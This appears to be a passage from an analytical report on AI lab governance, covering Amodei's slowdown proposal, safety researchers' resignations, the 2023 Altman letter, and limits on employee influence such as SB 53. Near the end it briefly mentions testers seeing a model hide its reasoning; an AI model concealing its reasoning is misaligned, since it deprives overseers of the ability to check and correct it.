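Critics saw a commercial motive in Amodei's plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would protect the companies from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors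 at the time and preparing to sell shares. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

A slowdown that applied to every company could help whichever one was ahead. Companies also had a political reason to propose one. The essay came four days after an Anthropic researcher's resignation alarmed Congress, and less than two months before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that volunteering for limits may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher ones.

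Executives' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their writing. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went public in November. That month, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also proposed a speed limit on using AI systems to build their successors, under which a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

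Anthropic has therefore accepted on its own at most about a quarter of the delay that Amodei would accept if the law also bound his rivals. One would expect this both from someone who sincerely fears that less careful companies would pull ahead and from someone who wants to keep a commercial lead. The commercial motive is harder to dismiss because Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would have made it difficult for the government to block a model. Outside the company, Amodei's November proposals had "a chilly reception", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

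Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Some insiders in the Axios report want companies to stop training new models now. They may care more about safety than he does, or think that one company can achieve more by stopping alone.

### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and his resignation alarmed Congress. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI and said neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. He said many executives share this fear privately but use milder language with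 the press. If so, their public estimates of the risk may be too low.

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up shares that would have vested after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up his Anthropic shares makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise the company's value, but it does not make his forecast right. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

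David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigor of nuclear plants. He criticized OpenAI's existing method, which is to release a product, look for problems and then improve its safeguards. He argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

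In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, an interview with Simon (2026), Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture. His argument partly resembles Diane Vaughan's account of NASA, where each flight that survived a damaged O-ring made the next one easier to approve. Unlike NASA in her account, OpenAI does try to fix the problems it finds. Trial and error can work well as long as each failure is small enough to recover from.

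Other safety staff had left OpenAI before them. Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. OpenAI had promised that team 20% of its computing power, but dissolved it after Leike and his co-leader left. The company had disbanded two more safety teams by February 2026. Its head of safety systems and its head of ethics had left by that August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

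Resignations show what the most worried people think, but they also change who remains. If the most worried tenth of a company leaves each year, the remaining staff will seem calmer even though nobody has changed their mind. People who think the work is too dangerous to do never join, so no count of staff opinion includes them. Anthropic may attract unusually worried people because its founders started it out of concern about safety. A comparison of its staff with its executives is therefore weak evidence about other companies.

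### The letter to bring back Sam Altman

In the largest collective action by staff at a frontier AI developer, employees supported an executive against the board that oversaw him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman.

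Employees had a financial reason to sign. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. The outside directors who had dismissed Altman owned no shares. This fits the idea that gain affects judgment, and here the staff had more to gain than the directors.

Employees may also have had reasons other than money to sign the letter. The board did not explain what Altman had done, so staff had little reason to think it was right to remove him. Many liked him or did not want to be among the few who refused to sign. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave. Some may have thought that moving everyone to Microsoft would be worse for safety than restoring Altman to a company with a nonprofit board. To separate money from these other motives, researchers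 could compare employees who had many shares to sell with those who had joined too recently to sell any. However, so few people refused to sign that the comparison might not reveal much.

The letter shows that most employees will act together, quickly and publicly, when they think their company is about to collapse. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed it in 2023, whereas 3.3% had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of its first day. But the letter was not a vote on safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

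### What limits the influence of staff

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and said the shares at stake were worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises. Altman apologized and said the company had never taken anyone's vested shares.

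While those terms applied, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on people who tried to publish research on AI's risks.

Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, so an employee who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous usually cannot describe it to outsiders without breaking a contract. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Bot Mutiny. The company may have had good grounds, but cases like this could make other employees more careful about what they say.

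People who quit can speak more freely, but they lose their say in the company's decisions. Robinson can no longer edit a safety report, and Coxon can no longer see Anthropic's newest models. Someone who stays may be able to delay one release or improve one test. But Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and he probably had more effect on Congress in a week than he could have had as a new employee.

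SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. Since January 2026, developers may not punish employees for these reports or use contracts to prevent them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and inform directors every quarter. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

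SB 53 protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer who trains models. The danger an employee reports must be specific and substantial, and the law does not protect people who go to the press. A tester who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and told the attorney general would have a strong case. The people who spoke to Axios probably would not, and neither would someone who posted on X that the industry was moving too fast.

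Anthropic's own channels have a similar limit, because they are for reporting breaches of its policy. None of these protections gives an employee the power to stop a release.

### Why staff and executives might disagree

An AI catastrophe would put engineers and executives in about equal physical danger, so that danger explains little of whatever disagreement there is between them. Financial gain is a more likely explanation, since a founder of Anthropic may own two thousand times as many shares as a typical employee. But the typical employee is also rich, and the founders, who have the most to gain, are among the most vocal in asking for limits.

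Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger because they knew the O-rings and it was their job to say whether the joint would hold. The staff who test AI models are in a similar position. When a model hides its reasoning, they see it before any executive reads a summary. Their job is to look for faults, while executives also have to think about customers, investors and rivals. If the people in the Axios report are right that executives have lost touch with the dangers, this difference is the most likely reason.

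The engineers' objection was much more precise than most public statements by AI staff, which concern the speed of the whole industry. The engineers objected to one launch because of one part, and the accident the next day proved them right. If an AI company never releases a model, nobody outside the company can check whether it was too dangerous to release.

Taking on a manager's role can also change what a person asks for, as Robert Lund's reversal at Thiokol suggests. Amodei researched the risks of AI in 2016 and now approves releases as a chief executive. He still says the danger is great, so his new role has not made him dismiss it as the shuttle managers did. But he wants a slowdown that his competitors would have to join, while a researcher with no company to run can ask their own employer to slow down first.
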